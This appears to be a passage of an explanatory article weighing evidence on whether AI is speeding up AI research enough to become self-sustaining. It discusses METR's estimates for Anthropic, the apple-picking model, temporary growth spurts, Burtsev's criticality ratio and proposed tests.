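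We can use METR's figures to estimate how much AI sped up software research if we assume that software and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden do for AI in general. If the total pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, software must have improved about 2.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.5 and 4.2 times. These speedups are substantial, but far below 12 times.

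The speed-up could look larger than it was because Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch's public index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and other multi-step work, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He thinks programming matters more for starting a feedback loop, so he would give more weight to Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models.

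Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the evidence.

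*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics objected to the lack of evidence and doubted that AI was responsible for Anthropic's progress. Some thought the progress came from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. METR's finding about training only partly answers this objection, since Anthropic may also have run more experiments. If so, some of the gain would come from computing power, an outside input, rather than from self-improvement.

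The essay also quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company already meets it. But meeting that definition doesn't necessarily meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. AI that doubled the speed of research and then stopped getting more useful might meet Anthropic's definition, but progress would slow again as discoveries got harder.

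METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

### Picking the low apples

AI's contribution could grow quickly and then stall if the models mostly find easy improvements. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty published an *apple-picking model* of AI research in April 2026. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the model, agents soon exhaust the easy improvements, and further searching then brings almost nothing.

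Suppose discoveries are apples in an orchard, with 100 within an AI's reach and 1,000 higher up. One AI picks ten apples a day and finishes in ten days. Ten copies finish in one day, but they can't reach any more apples than one can. Someone who measured only the first day would miss this limit and conclude that ten times as many AIs make research ten times as fast. A new model that reaches higher would bring another burst of picking, but the feedback could continue only if each burst yielded enough apples to build a model that reached higher still.

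The NanoGPT test fits this description, since the agents' early gains soon levelled off. METR uses such tests to measure an *expenditure horizon*, the amount of spending at which people and AI agents achieve the same gain. Agents achieve more than people on budgets smaller than this, but less on larger ones. If the horizon rose with each new model, that would be a sign that AI was finding harder improvements, not just finding the easy ones faster.

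Naam makes a similar point about large numbers of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026). He argues that running more agents helps a company solve many problems quickly, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very fast and may stop. He finds much smaller gains in real experiments than those assumed in models that predict an explosion, though he concedes there are few experiments so far.

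The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that AI is best at collecting easy gains, but he thinks there may be enough of them to take AI a long way. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI advanced suddenly, by combining great persistence with superhuman ability. The same article describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion and Patel's could both be right if many easy improvements remain.

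Tests of whole research projects show more clearly what AI can't yet do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

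These are only two cases, but they contrast with tests that have a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later. Someone reproducing a paper already knows the question and the expected result, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects had to judge for themselves whether they had found anything convincing.

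### How a spurt could end

An acceleration that relies on easily checked work could be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In their example, a system depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, and AI can improve the half of the process that is easy to check.

| Gain in the part that AI can improve | Total cost of training | Overall gain in efficiency |
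|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 50.05 | 2 times |

When AI first improves its half of the process tenfold, training becomes 82 percent more efficient. A second tenfold improvement adds 9 percent, and a third adds less than 1 percent. Progress could therefore pass the threshold for acceleration at first and then fall back below it. It would pick up again if AI or people learned to improve the other half.

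A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches its best possible performance. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI is well suited to optimising such programs because a computer can immediately time the new version against the old. Designing a better kind of neural network is harder to check, since a design's advantages may appear only in a large and expensive training run.

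Tests can hide the end of a spurt if they cover the same kinds of work as the spurt. An index full of programming problems might keep rising quickly while AI got no better at choosing research questions. Naam expects AI to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics without gaining equally good judgement elsewhere.

### Signs that progress has become self-sustaining

Faster progress alone would not show that AI had crossed the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a condition much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. He divides the gain that AI feeds back into research by the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, improvements grow from one round to the next. In his basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing this ratio, so a company can improve its models very quickly while the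 ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because the extra gains are small at first.

Burtsev counts only the gains that last through the whole development process. Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 20 percent, but staff have time to check and use only half of its output, so the actual gain is 10 percent. If research has meanwhile become 15 percent harder, the ratio of the gain to the added difficulty is about 0.7. If staff could use nine tenths of the output, the ratio would be 1.2. A company might thus cross the threshold of 1 by reviewing AI's work faster, without building a better model.

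The most direct test would be for a company to randomly give some research teams a new model and others the previous one, with the same staff and computing power. If the new model scored two ECI points higher, the teams using it would have to produce roughly a third more research than the others to reach the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculate. The company would need to count finished improvements to its models rather than lines of code, which can multiply without much effect on progress. Anthropic's engineers, for example, merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

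Companies could also publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast their software is improving. These figures would help us estimate both r and AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know what share of technical advances AI makes. A rising share would be more convincing if it included new designs and methods, not just faster versions of existing programs.

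Even stronger evidence would come from a company whose progress kept speeding up over several generations of models while its staff and computing power stayed the same. The speedup would have to last that long because a single burst could come from easy improvements that soon run out. Leading companies are unlikely to stop growing to test this, but one could run a small version of the test with a separate group and a fixed budget.

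*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new measurements may not settle whether an explosion is coming, because people start from very different assumptions about how AI research works. If a company's pace of research doubled, for instance, a sceptic could expect the easy gains to run out, while someone who expected an explosion could see the doubling as its beginning. They could still make different predictions about the next two or three generations of AI.

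A company that measured only its own research might also miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that several companies can sustain an acceleration together when none could alone, because they learn from each other's improvements. Suppose two equal companies each have a ratio of 0.8 and gain another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Both would conclude from their internal data that their gains were fading, but the combined ratio would be 1.1.
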